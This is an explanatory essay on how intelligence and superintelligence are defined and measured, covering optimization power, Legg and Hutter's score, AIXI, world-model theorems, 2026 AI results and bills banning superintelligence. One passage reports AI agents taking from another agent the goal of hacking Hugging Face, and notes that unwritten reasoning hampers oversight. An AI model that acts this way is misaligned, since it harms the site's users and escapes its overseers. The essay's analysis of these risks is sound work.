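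Money pumps make a good case for transitivity but a weaker one for completeness. Suppose Dana cannot rank a career in music against one in law. She isn't indifferent between them either, because an extra $100 a year for the music job would not settle the matter. She might therefore trade the music job for the law job, and later trade the law job for the same music job at $100 less, which is a loss. But she can prevent this without ranking music against law, by refusing any option that is worse than one she has already given up. The online debate over the post *There are no coherence theorems* centers on completeness. One commenter replied that critics still needed a more compelling case against completeness, and against other ways of exploiting an inconsistent agent.

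The dispute matters in practice because researchers now try to measure language models' preferences. *Utility Engineering* (2025) describes a procedure for asking a model to choose between outcomes and calculating utilities from its answers. If a questioner makes Dana choose between music and law, her answer looks like a preference even though she has none. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) raises this objection to the human preference data that companies use in training, because the people surveyed generally can't answer that two options are incomparable. Forced choices can also make a fully rational person look erratic.

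### Does everything have a utility function?

Another objection, from the AI researcher Rohin Shah, is that any behavior perfectly maximizes some expected utility, because a utility function can give 1 to exactly that sequence of actions and 0 to every other. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, from AI Impacts, gives the example of a creature that just twitches on the ground. Even the fruit trader maximizes expected utility if it values going around in circles. The theorem therefore can't show that an intelligent machine will pursue goals in the ordinary sense.

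This is logically correct, and Katja Grace, the AI Impacts page's main author, accepts it. She replies that inconsistency is wasteful, so an agent that already cares about something has a reason to become more consistent. Two people who want to go to different places and keep taking turns at the wheel will not get far in any direction. A creature that trades each red ball for anywhere from ten to fifteen blue ones will probably settle on a fixed rate of about twelve, and is much less likely to adopt an unrelated goal such as riding a dolphin. In most cases, becoming more consistent should also make an agent pursue its goals more forcefully.

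Grace says this applies only if the agent notices the inconsistency, stands to lose enough to bother, regards the loss as a reason to change, and can change its own preferences. She acknowledges that the pressure may often be too weak to matter.

Levine describes a stronger source of pressure outside the agent. In *reinforcement learning*, the main technique for training AI agents, developers score a system's actions with a numerical reward and strengthen whatever scores well. A strategy that wastes time going in circles earns less, so training tends to remove it. This doesn't guarantee that the trained system's goal is the reward, and Levine notes that it often isn't, especially in settings unlike its training. The decent reasons to expect goal-directed machines therefore come from how developers train AI, not from the theorem, which describes how an agent would choose if it already cared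 about outcomes.

Shah's all-purpose utility function also has a practical defect. Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) proposes crediting a system with a goal only if this shortens our description of what it does. The twitching creature's utility function is just a list of its twitches, so it neither shortens the description nor helps us predict anything. "Stockfish plays to win" is only four words long, and it lets us correctly predict the results of thousands of games. By the same test, we shouldn't say that a coin that always lands heads wants to land heads, since "it always lands heads" is just as short.

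### Optimization power

The same essay proposes a way to measure steering: rank all possible outcomes according to the agent's preferences, then find the share that are at least as good as the one the agent reached. The agent's *optimization power* in bits is −log₂ of that share, or the number of times we would have to halve the full set of outcomes to get down to it.

Twenty coins on a table can lie in 2^20, or 1,048,576, different patterns of heads and tails. If someone wants as many heads as possible and gets all twenty, only that one pattern is at least as good, so she has exerted 20 bits of steering. With nineteen heads, 21 patterns are at least as good, and the figure drops to 15.6 bits. With ten heads it is under 0.8 bits, about what we'd expect if she had thrown the coins at random. If she had wanted tails, twenty heads would count as zero bits, because every other pattern would have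 been better.

One advantage of the measure is that it doesn't depend on how the agent works, only on how surprising such a good result would be if nobody had been steering. But the measure has several weaknesses, and Yudkowsky himself says we can't calculate it for the vast majority of real problems.

This measure uses only the order of the outcomes. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) points out that reaching the second best of three outcomes ought to count for more if it is nearly as good as the best than if it is barely better than the worst, but it scores 0.58 bits either way. Replacing the ranking with utilities is hard because their zero point and unit are arbitrary. Measuring every utility from the worst possible outcome would fix the zero point, but then adding a catastrophe with no chance of happening would change everyone's score.

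The result also depends on what would have happened by default. A commenter on that post imagines two buttons, one that brings about the best possible world and one that delivers a taco. They are equally easy to press, but pressing the first scores vastly more bits. Similarly, getting a taco in a desert should count for more than getting one in Berkeley, but to say how much more, we need to know how likely a taco is in each place when nobody is trying to get one. The commenter thinks finding the right default is basically the whole problem.

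The measure also ignores effort. A machine that throws twenty coins repeatedly until all land heads needs about a million throws on average, but scores the same 20 bits as someone who turns them over by hand. Readers of the 2008 essay objected that it left out the number of trials, and that wealth and power also let people achieve unlikely things. Yudkowsky answered that he did not equate intelligence with raw bits in one domain. He defines it as "efficient cross-domain optimization," which also requires using resources sparingly and succeeding across many domains.

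We also have to know the goal before we look at the result. If someone tosses a coin thirty times and then announces that he wanted that exact sequence, the formula gives him 30 bits for a random result. Yudkowsky proposes using part of the evidence to infer what the agent wants and part to infer how capable it is. The combined hypothesis must then predict what happens next well enough to justify its complexity.

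### Legg and Hutter's score

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, put breadth at the center. After comparing dozens of informal definitions, they settled on intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments," and turned this into a formula:

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*).

Here *π* is the agent and *μ* is an environment. At each step the agent receives an observation and a reward from the environment, then takes an action. *V*, which the definition caps at 1, is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so each extra bit of complexity halves the environment's weight, as in Solomonoff induction. The sum runs over every environment a computer program can describe.

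Suppose there were only two environments, one with a 3-bit description and the other with a 10-bit one. A specialist that collects the full reward only in the complicated environment scores 1/1,024, while a mediocre generalist that collects half the reward only in the simple one scores 1/16, which is 64 times as much. For this reason IBM's chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have earned reward and usually repeats the best one.

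Foresight also raises the score. In one example, an agent can rest at the bottom of a playground slide for a small reward or climb to the top for none. Sliding down then gives a reward sixteen times as large as the one for resting. A program that looks only one step ahead never climbs, while one that looks two steps ahead does.

An agent can steer toward any goal, so Legg and Hutter average over goals. The environment sets the goal through its rewards, and the agent has to work out what that goal is. The drawback is that a brilliant strategist with a fixed aim of its own and no interest in the reward would score badly, because the score measures how well an agent pursues a reward that somebody else sets.

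Hutter defined an agent, *AIXI*, that has the highest possible score by construction. It combines a Solomonoff predictor with a planner. The planner considers every possible sequence of future actions and consequences, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward according to the predictor's mixture of programs. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues explain in *From AGI to ASI* (2026) that AIXI needs no separate instruction to explore. When it is uncertain, learning more tends to bring higher rewards later, so exploratory actions have a high expected reward. It stops exploring once it no longer expects learning more to increase its total reward.

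AIXI is best only on average. Legg and Hutter imagine a man who lays twenty $10 notes on a table and, for each one, asks the player "Yes or No?" The player wins the note by saying yes. By the thirteenth note, any sensible player has learned to say yes, but this time the man shoots the player for it. A player who hadn't noticed the pattern might have said no and survived. A single game isn't enough to distinguish good judgment from luck, so their definition of intelligence averages over all games.

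The main drawback is that nobody can calculate the score, because no program can compute *K* in general. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) set out to build a practical test from the definition, using a finite sample of environments. Programmers can also approximate AIXI itself, but according to Genewein and colleagues, the brute-force versions need rapidly growing amounts of computing for each further step in intelligence.

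The weighting is also open to dispute. Legg and Hutter justify it by Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports tying intelligence to good decisions across many environments but rejects this justification. Which environments count as simple also depends on the choice of programming language. Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, acknowledge the criticism that performance averaged over all computable worlds may be a poor guide to performance in ours. They also name another flaw in AIXI. It is not computable, so it is not one of the programs in its own mixture and can't represent itself as part of the world. Recent work extends the theory to agents that can.

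Nobody knows what a person would score on either measure. This is the biggest gap in the comparison with humans, and it means that neither measure can establish that a machine steers better than people. Legg and Hutter thought people would do well in very simple environments but suspected that human brains, which specialize in handling input from human senses, might not do especially well elsewhere. In practice, researchers give people and machines the same goal and see who gets closer.

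### How steering and prediction depend on each other

AIXI plans using a predictor, and a proof now shows that something similar holds for less ideal agents. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Everitt and Abel (2025) showed that if an agent does well enough at a sufficiently varied set of multi-step goals, its behavior contains an accurate model of its environment. An algorithm can use the agent's choices to recover the probability that each action leads from one situation to another. Levine reports that for goals made of *n* steps in a row, the error in each probability shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, so quadrupling the length of the goals an agent can handle halves the error. The original proof covered only agents that see everything relevant and never act at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) removes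 both restrictions and shows that less general agents already contain enough information to recover a world model.

An earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt, which Levine explains, shows how to infer an AI's model of the world from its choices. Suppose drug A works only if a patient has a certain hidden trait, and drug B works only if the patient lacks it. An experimenter varies the chance of the trait and watches which drug an AI doctor prescribes. If the AI switches from B to A when the chance passes 40 percent, it must rate the two drugs equally at that point. So 0.4 times A's cure rate equals 0.6 times B's, and the AI is treating A as one and a half times as effective as B. The theorem does not show where in the machine this model sits, or whether it has a recognizable form there. It also assumes that we know the AI's goal. We can't recover both the goal and the beliefs from behavior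 alone, because many combinations of the two produce the same actions.

A thermostat has no such model, so if someone connects its output to an air conditioner instead of a heater, it will respond to cold by making the room colder. To succeed after changes like that, an agent has to know what its actions do.

Prediction also depends on steering. The scientist described earlier, for example, has to design an experiment and find stronger magnets halfway through. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that thinking itself requires steering, because nobody can consider everything at once. To get a result, a good predictor has to choose which questions to think about, in what order and with what tools.

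Some neuroscientists treat steering as a form of prediction. In their theory, *active inference*, the agent's goal is a probability distribution *g* over the observations *x* it would like to make. It picks the plan that minimizes expected surprise, −log *g*(*x*), minus a bonus for the information it expects to gain. An animal whose goal puts nearly all the probability on a body temperature of 37°C finds cold "surprising" and looks for warmth. Levine shows that minimizing expected surprise is the same as maximizing expected utility, with log *g* as the utility. The agent has no reason to shut itself in a dark, quiet room, as critics objected it would, if *g* gives dark rooms a low probability or the information bonus is large enough. Somebody or something still has to supply *g*, and that choice is as free as the choice of a utility function.

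The review in Reason denies that any of this unites prediction and steering. It argues that if good forecasts require experiments, systems that can't act will simply be unable to make certain forecasts. Steering also takes feedback, memory, means of acting and persistent goals, which a language model on its own lacks.

The supplement treats prediction and steering as distinct. It makes only the engineering claim that real AI systems don't have separate modules for each, so developers can't count on building a superhuman predictor that never steers. The reviewer's point about missing parts applies more strongly to a bare chatbot than to an AI agent running in a loop, which gets feedback, stores notes, takes actions and keeps to a goal at least until its task is done.

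Reason also objects that markets meet the definition, since they predict scarcity through prices and direct resources to where people value them most. It argues that nobody designed markets or fully understands them, yet they have brought prosperity instead of catastrophe. The authors would accept that markets predict, since the stock market is their own example of a predictor. They use it to show how hard a good predictor is to beat. Warren Buffett made $12 billion in six years from Bank of America after the financial crisis, but he out-predicted the market on one company among a huge number.

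Markets respond to what people want and will pay for because people do the buying and selling. Levine similarly argues that companies, states and armies stay roughly in line with human interests partly because they consist of humans, and that they might drift from those interests if AI agents took over most of the work. Markets show that a powerful process nobody understands can still be good for people, but we can infer much less from them about a machine whose goals come from training.

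### Foreseeing the winner but not the moves

We can be almost certain that Stockfish will beat us even though we can't predict the moves that will determine the result. The supplement explains that a player who knows all the rules of chess still can't work out most of their consequences. When Stockfish gives up a rook for no visible reason, the move is evidence that we have missed something in the position, because we already trust Stockfish to play well. We would call the same move a blunder if a beginner made it. More generally, Yudkowsky argues that it is useful to talk about a system's goals when we can predict a narrow final outcome but not the detailed steps that lead to it.

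The forecast requires a game in which skill can affect the outcome, as well as a skilled player with a known goal. A reader of the 2008 essay placed games on a scale from fair roulette, where intelligence doesn't help, through blackjack, where it helps a little, to chess. Stockfish would have no advantage at roulette, and it couldn't win at chess if it started with only a king.

### Results from 2026

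Outside board games, machines have succeeded most clearly at tasks where a computer can check the result. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million each. The proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Genewein and colleagues list it alongside several other results. AI systems have refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how hard certain logic problems are, and proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns how far quantum computers can outpace ordinary ones. OpenAI also generated hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a single batch, many of them in a form that the proof checker Lean can verify.

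A page of random symbols has almost no chance of being a valid proof, so producing one takes enormous optimization power. But the objection about effort applies here. Genewein and colleagues count these results among achievements that currently take a lot of money and computing. They argue that falling costs could in principle make such runs widely affordable, since by their conservative estimate the computing cost of a fixed task falls by at least 75% each year.

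Mathematics suits machines unusually well, because a proof checker can show whether a proof is valid and nobody has to decide which of two imperfect outcomes is better. Software comes close, since programmers can test a program by running it. Genewein and colleagues give two examples from software. In one, AI translated Bun, a project of about 500,000 lines, from one programming language to another in under two weeks. In the other, it found and confirmed nearly a thousand flaws in the core of the Linux operating system that could give users privileges they shouldn't have, and drafted repairs.

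Results in medicine can't be checked as quickly. The same list includes AI agents that rank hypotheses about new uses for existing drugs by holding tournaments between them, but someone still has to test the drugs. In none of these examples did people and machines compete at the same goal with the same resources. The examples are good evidence that machines can hit very small targets, but they don't measure how far machines are ahead of or behind people at steering in general.

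In all these cases, people chose the goal. But Levine recounts that in July 2026, hundreds of AI agents took up the goal of hacking Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, and that they got this goal from another AI agent, not a human. Investigators reconstructed the hack from the agents' written reasoning about how to carry it out. Newer models can increasingly reason without writing it down, which will make it harder to find out what they are steering toward.

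## How far above human, and on which tasks

To call a machine a superintelligence, we have to decide which people it must beat, at which tasks and by how much. Published definitions differ so widely on these choices that the same machine could be a superintelligence under one definition and fall short of artificial general intelligence (AGI) under another.

The standard for superintelligence can vary greatly depending on which people the machine is compared with. The median adult cannot write an operating system, a brilliant programmer can write a small one, and a large company can write one that runs on a billion machines. The list of tasks might include every kind of mental work, only the kinds that matter in practice, or anything the machine could learn to do. Margins are the hardest to compare because they have no common unit. A chess player rated 400 points above an opponent should score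 about 10 points in every 11 games, but there is no such rating system for novels or peace treaties.

### From the cleverest person to a whole field of experts

In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever" (quoted in Yudkowsky, *Superintelligent*, 2016). Under this definition, a machine doesn't qualify if a clever person can keep up with it in even one intellectual activity.

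Later definitions are looser. Bostrom (2009), in *Superintelligence*, required a machine to be general and to far outdo "the best human brains in every significant cognitive domain," so a machine could fail at things that don't matter and still qualify. His better-known definition, which *AI as IA* (2025) quotes, covers any mind that does far better than humans "in virtually all domains of interest." That wording allows a few exceptions even in domains that matter, and it doesn't mention the best brains. Bostrom also wrote of "domain-specific" superintelligences, a label that would fit the chess program Stockfish.

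Yudkowsky's 2016 page, written for the reference site Arbital, grades a machine separately in each domain:

- *Subhuman*: worse than most humans.
- *Par-human*: about as good as most humans, better in some places and worse in others.
- *Weakly superhuman*: better than all humans most of the time, and better than most humans all of the time.
- *Strongly superhuman*: better than all humans by a significant margin.
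- *Optimal*: impossible to improve on.

A superintelligence must be strongly superhuman or optimal in every cognitive domain. The definition includes "optimal" because a large lead is impossible at some tasks. Two perfect players of tic-tac-toe always draw, and no forecaster can do better on average than to give a fair coin a 50 percent chance of heads. Yudkowsky adds that the real world allows actions beyond the moves on the board, so a superintelligence that badly wanted to win a real game of tic-tac-toe might sabotage its opponent.

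The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* defines two grades of AI, superhuman AI and superintelligence. Only superintelligence, the higher grade, requires a machine to outdo groups as well as individuals. Including groups matters because organizations produce most difficult human achievements, from vaccines to moon landings.

Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind replaced the single threshold with levels. They rate a system's breadth separately from its performance, which they measure by the share of skilled adults it matches or outperforms. The levels are "competent" (at least 50 percent), "expert" (90), "virtuoso" (99) and "superhuman" (100), with an "emerging" level below them for systems about as good as an unskilled person. They use the term artificial superintelligence (ASI) only for a general system at the superhuman level.

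Genewein and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, set the highest threshold for superintelligence in their 2026 report. They use "AGI" for a system at the median human level on most cognitive tasks, and they expect the first one to already be superhuman at many tasks. An ASI must outperform large, well-coordinated groups of experts on virtually all tasks. They suggest picturing tens of thousands of experts who spend ten years on a single problem, using the technology of 2010. The ASI must reliably do better in perhaps a tenth of the time. With 20,000 experts, that means outdoing 200,000 person-years of work in one year. The ASI may itself be a collective of millions of copies.

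The 2010 date keeps the standard fixed. People get better at most tasks as their tools improve, and if the experts could use any tool, they could first build a superintelligence and then give it the problem. Genewein and colleagues also considered defining an ASI as a machine whose results would not improve if a large group of people were added to it. That standard could be much harder to meet, since people might still improve the results of very capable machines. They rejected it partly because readers might conclude that people would be obsolete, when somebody would still have to direct the machine toward results that people find worthwhile.

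Machines may already have passed the test with the 20,000 experts on single problems. Mathematicians had worked on the Navier–Stokes problem for far longer than ten years when OpenAI's system solved it. But to meet the definition, a system must do this on virtually all tasks, including many where the answer is harder to check.

Company leaders use looser wording. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, notes in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025) that people often take AGI to mean matching human performance at all tasks, and he defines superintelligence as going far beyond that. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, prefers the term "powerful AI." His definition in *The Adolescence of Technology* includes being smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields.

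### Definitions in bans and bills

The wording of the definition matters more when someone proposes to ban superintelligence. The *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) calls for a prohibition until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable. The Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, released it on October 22, according to Asia Times. The call itself does not define superintelligence, but the text printed with it describes systems that "can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks." Three months later, the House of Lords heard that the definition was still debated, according to Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI* (2026).

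In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress, under which violators would face up to 20 years in prison. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the bill defines a superintelligence as a system that either beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

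The sponsors' earlier summary, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, set an even lower threshold. It included systems that only "match" human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks," along with systems that could easily be modified to do so. That is close to the definition of artificial *general* intelligence in another Senate bill, S. 2604. According to the text on congress.wiki, the bill defines AGI as systems with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks.

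Neither version of the Sanders definition specifies which humans it means, and a company whose staff could go to prison needs to know. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), OpenAI released its model Astra on the day Sanders announced the bill, and the company's president said it could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. If that is correct, and AGI means the level of a median adult, Astra may already have met the definition in the summary. If the definition means the best specialist in each field, Astra probably had not met it.

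A third Senate bill, S. 2938, defines superintelligence by both performance and behavior. According to Congress Docket's summary, a superintelligence can operate on its own for long periods, does better than humans across domains, and could modify itself to get around human control.

A British bill defines superintelligence by the threat a system poses to national security, without comparing it to humans. The nonprofit ControlAI drafted the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it in September 2026. It defines a superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage national security because it is able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. This definition captures the danger that worries the bill's supporters, but whether a system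 qualifies depends on the state's defences as well as the system's abilities. If the police improved their computer security, the same program might no longer count as a superintelligence. The definition might also cover a program that was brilliant at hacking and useless at everything else.

Both the Sanders bill and the British one also rely on criteria that inspectors can check more easily. The Sanders bill would pause work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations and ban systems with "precursor characteristics." According to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), these include a system's ability to deceive people, help design weapons of mass destruction and modify its own functions. The British bill lists four "precursor skills": cyberattack, manipulating people, acquiring money and developing dangerous technology.

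An operation count is easy to audit but only a rough guide to ability. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance falls by about a factor of three each year. If a system takes 10^25 operations to train one year, a system with the same abilities would take about 3.3 × 10^24 the next, and would fall below the pause's limit.

Neither bill seemed likely to pass when its sponsors introduced it. The Associated Press reported in *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (ABC News, 2026) that the American bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Pinsent Masons notes in *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* that bills like Sobel's, which lack government backing, very rarely become law. Some politicians also use the word "superintelligence" for AI that already exists. Roll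 Call reports that President Trump told the United Nations he would call AI "superintelligence" because the word "artificial" makes it sound fake.

### Whether people are the right yardstick

Some researchers object to measuring machines against people at all. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder, Yann LeCun and colleagues (2026) argue that human intelligence is not general. They say evolution tuned it to the tasks that kept our ancestors alive, and that we can't perceive our own blind spots. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the best chess player in history. An ordinary computer can beat him, so they consider him good at chess only in comparison with other humans, who are bad at it. *AI as IA* makes the related observation that writers typically explain superintelligence as human general intelligence, but more of it.

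Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that the brain is general in the same sense as a computer, because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. Both claims can be true, because Musk and Hassabis are describing what a brain could do without those limits.

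Goldfeder and colleagues propose *Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* as a better goal for the field. Such a system could learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and could also learn useful tasks that humans can't do. They would measure it by how quickly it learns new skills, because the list of possible skills is endless and nobody could finish testing them one at a time.

How fast a system learns depends on whether speed is measured in time or in amount of practice. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero taught itself superhuman chess in less than a day, much faster than any person could, but it played millions of games against itself to do so, far more than a person would need. The proposal also sets no minimum speed and, by its own admission, leaves "utility" undefined, so somebody still has to decide which tasks are worth learning. It still uses humans as the standard of comparison, because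 "exceed humans" is part of the definition.

The group also argues that truly general systems are infeasible, citing the "no free lunch" theorem that no learning method is best for every problem. But the theorem gives equal weight to all possible problems, and nearly all are patternless noise. It doesn't prevent one system from beating people at every problem that has some structure to learn. Goldfeder and colleagues point out that large "general" models often send each query to a specialized part of the network. That may well be the best way to build them, but if the parts together beat people at virtually everything, the system would still fit Bostrom's definition.

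How much the objection matters depends on what the definition is for. An engineer choosing a research goal has little reason to care where humans fall on the scale. But someone asking whether people could compete with a machine, or keep control of it, has to compare the two.

### A system that wins 95 tasks out of 100

Suppose testers give a machine 100 equally important mental tasks. On 95 it beats the best person in the world by a wide margin, and on the other five it does worse than most adults. We can then apply each definition to this machine.

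| Definition | Whom it must beat | At what | By how much | Does the machine qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | The cleverest person | All intellectual activities | Far | No |
| Bostrom, 2009 | The best human brains | Every significant domain | Vastly | No |
| Bostrom's later version | Humans | Virtually all domains of interest | Greatly | Borderline |
| Yudkowsky, 2016 | All humans | All cognitive domains | Significantly, unless already optimal | No |
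| Supplement: superhuman AI | The most capable individuals | A wide range of difficult tasks, overall | Clearly, perhaps slightly | Probably |
| Supplement: superintelligence | Individuals and real groups | Every practically important domain | No contest | No |
| Morris and colleagues, top level | All skilled adults | A wide range of mental tasks | Any lead | Probably |
| Genewein and colleagues | Large groups of experts | Virtually all tasks | Reliably, about ten times faster | Not on this evidence |
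| Suleyman | Humans | All tasks | Far | No, and it isn't AGI either |
| *Statement on Superintelligence* | All humans | Essentially all cognitive tasks | Significantly | Borderline |
| Goldfeder and colleagues | Humans | Any human task, after learning it | Any lead | Only if it can learn the other five |
| US bill | Humans, unspecified | Most domains or tasks | Any lead | Yes |
| British bill | The state's authorities | Keeping control | Enough for serious damage | Depends on which tasks it wins |

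The American bill would ban this machine, but the machine would not even count as AGI under the usage Suleyman describes. The results differ almost entirely because one definition uses "most" and the other uses "all." The test by Genewein and colleagues fails for a different reason. It compares the machine with the best individual, which does not show how the machine would do against 20,000 experts.

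The figure of 95 also depends on how the testers divide the tasks. Suppose 90 of the 95 wins are in separate branches of mathematics. If the testers count mathematics as one task, the same machine wins six tasks out of eleven, which is still "most" tasks but not "virtually all."

Another decision is whether strength in one area can make up for weakness in another. Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, combines scores on ten abilities, such as planning and memory, with a geometric mean, which multiplies scores instead of adding them. With equal weights, a system that scores 1 on nine abilities and 0.1 on the tenth has an ordinary average of 0.91 but a geometric mean of 0.79. If the tenth score is zero, so is the geometric mean. Chojecki's highest level requires a system to beat teams of experts in every family of tasks.

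It makes sense to penalize lopsided systems because some abilities support all the others. Being unable to write limericks matters very little, but a machine that can't learn from its mistakes may do well on each of 95 short tests and still fail at any project that lasts a year.

### What prediction and steering add

Most of these definitions refer to "cognitive performance" or "intellectual activities" without explaining how to compare two performances. Dividing intelligence into prediction and steering partly solves this, because forecasters can be compared by their logarithmic scores and steerers by how close they get to the same goal.

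It also puts results ahead of lists of skills. A machine that is hopeless at five tasks may still get them done by paying a person or building another program. ControlAI's bill covers this case by treating a skill as the system's own even if people supply the resources or carry out the steps, as long as they do so at the system's direction. Some weaknesses are harder to make up for this way. For example, a machine with poor judgment about whom to trust would also choose its helpers badly.

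By Yudkowsky's standard, a superintelligence is better than humans at prediction if no person can tell which way its estimates are likely to be wrong, and better at steering if no person can identify a plan that would serve its goals better than the one it follows. He calls a system that meets both conditions *efficient* relative to humans. Its estimate of the number of hydrogen atoms in the Sun might be wrong, for example, but a person shouldn't be able to say that it is probably 10 percent too low because hydrogen atoms are light, since the estimate would already account for that. He compares such a claim to predicting, without private information, that Microsoft's stock will rise 20 percent in six months.

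A machine is not efficient, and so not a superintelligence in this sense, if people can reliably correct its forecasts in some field or reach its goals better than it does. Critics would have to beat the machine repeatedly to show this, because a single odd-looking decision might turn out well, as Stockfish's rook sacrifice did. But an efficient machine could be only slightly ahead of the best people, just good enough that nobody can improve on its answers.

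The phrase "almost every" is still vague, because it doesn't specify how much each prediction problem counts. There are infinitely many such problems, and nearly all are of no interest, such as guessing the last digit of every car's odometer at noon. Legg and Hutter's formula gives more weight to simpler environments, but nobody can calculate the result. The supplement's phrase "practically important" is easier to apply, but people can disagree about what is important. The weighting can change who wins, as it does when people and language models compete at predicting text.

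### Why its authors accept a rough definition

Yudkowsky and Soares call their definitions very rough but think they are good enough. They point out that there was no exact day on which computers reached human level at chess, but computers had certainly reached it by the time they could easily beat the world champion. Their argument rests on three simple claims: AI will probably acquire whatever lets humans, but not chimpanzees, build rockets and cities; it will eventually surpass humans; and powerful AI will probably pursue goals of its own. They say none of these claims depends on whether ChatGPT is "really" intelligent, just as seeing a truck coming doesn't require knowing how its engine works.

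They also think the exact threshold matters little because an AI could cause human extinction without being superintelligent. They mostly use "superhuman" and "superintelligent" interchangeably, and distinguish them mainly in a scenario where the AI starts out only slightly smarter than people. On his 2016 page, Yudkowsky likewise expected most problems in controlling advanced AI to appear before full superintelligence. He advised writers to name the specific ability that causes a problem instead of attributing it to superintelligence in general.

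This defense works for a machine that is far above every threshold, as Stockfish now is at chess. It doesn't help with a machine like the one that wins 95 tasks out of 100, and regulators would have to judge such borderline cases before any clear ones. A law that bans superintelligence therefore needs a more exact definition than a book that warns about it does.

An imprecise definition of superintelligence does little harm to the claim that physics allows it, as long as the argument supports a demanding definition. If physics allows a machine that beats tens of thousands of experts at virtually all tasks, it also allows one that beats the best individual at most of them. Evidence that a machine could slightly outdo the best person would establish that superhuman AI is possible, but would leave open whether physics allows a lead as large as the word "superintelligence" implies.

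## Why the brain is not thought to be a physical ceiling

The usual argument that physics allows a mind better than ours starts from the fact that brains exist. It has four premises:

1. Brains are physical systems, and they predict and steer.
2. Whatever one physical system does, another could do too. Nothing about predicting or steering requires neurons.
3. Brains evolved under constraints, such as how much food an animal can find, that have nothing to do with the best possible thinking.
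4. It would be a coincidence if the best brain that could evolve under those constraints were also the best mind that physics allows.

If all four are true, physics very probably allows machines that predict and steer better than people do. Conn (2015), in *The Superintelligence Control Problem*, quotes a version of this argument by the AI safety researcher Daniel Dewey. Dewey grants that physics and computational complexity limit any intelligent system, but thinks that human brains, and even whole societies, are "probably far from these limits."

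The first two premises imply that a machine could do what a brain does, but not that it could do better. The third premise matters most, because if brains had evolved only to think well, with unlimited time and food, they might well be close to the physical limit.

The fourth premise has exceptions, because evolved organs sometimes reach a physical limit. A rod cell in the human eye can respond to a single photon, the smallest possible amount of light. But animals have needed to see in dim light for hundreds of millions of years, whereas hardly any of our ancestors needed to do long division. MIRI's *The Problem* gives mental arithmetic as an example of a skill at which people are far from optimal, and even a pocket calculator does it better. It also reports that DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero went from knowing nothing about the board game Go to beating every human player in three days, without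 studying any human games. Machines already outperform people at these tasks, so the argument from evolution matters only for tasks at which people still do better.

### What held brains back

How much the birth canal limits brain size is less clear than MIRI and an article in the magazine Skeptic suggest. MIRI uses it as its main example of a constraint, because it can widen only so far before it interferes with walking upright. But a newborn's brain is less than a third of its adult size, so most of the growth happens after birth, when the pelvis no longer matters. Neanderthals, who gave birth through similar pelvises, had brains at least as large as ours on average.

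In 2012, the anthropologist Holly Dunsworth and colleagues calculated that a pelvis about three centimeters wider would let human babies be born with brains as developed as a newborn chimpanzee's. They doubted that this would make walking much harder, and proposed that birth happens when the fetus needs more energy than the mother can supply. In 2015, Anna Warrener and colleagues found that people with wider hips did not use more energy to walk or run. Other researchers still defend a pelvic limit, partly because a wider pelvis gives less support to the organs above it. The pelvis may well limit a baby's head size, but it is a weak explanation for adult brain size.

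The food an animal can find limits how much energy its brain can use. An adult human's brain is about 2 percent of body weight but uses about 20 percent of the body's energy at rest. Christopher Kuzawa and colleagues estimated in 2014 that this share peaks at about two thirds in early childhood, around the age when the rest of the body grows most slowly. Biologists disagree about how our ancestors met this demand. Leslie Aiello and Peter Wheeler proposed in 1995 that a smaller gut freed up the energy. Ana Navarrete and colleagues compared 100 mammal species in 2011 and did not find that trade-off, but they did find that species with larger brains tend to carry less fat. Brains use energy efficiently, but an animal that had to find ten times as much food for its brain would starve, whereas a data center can buy more electricity.

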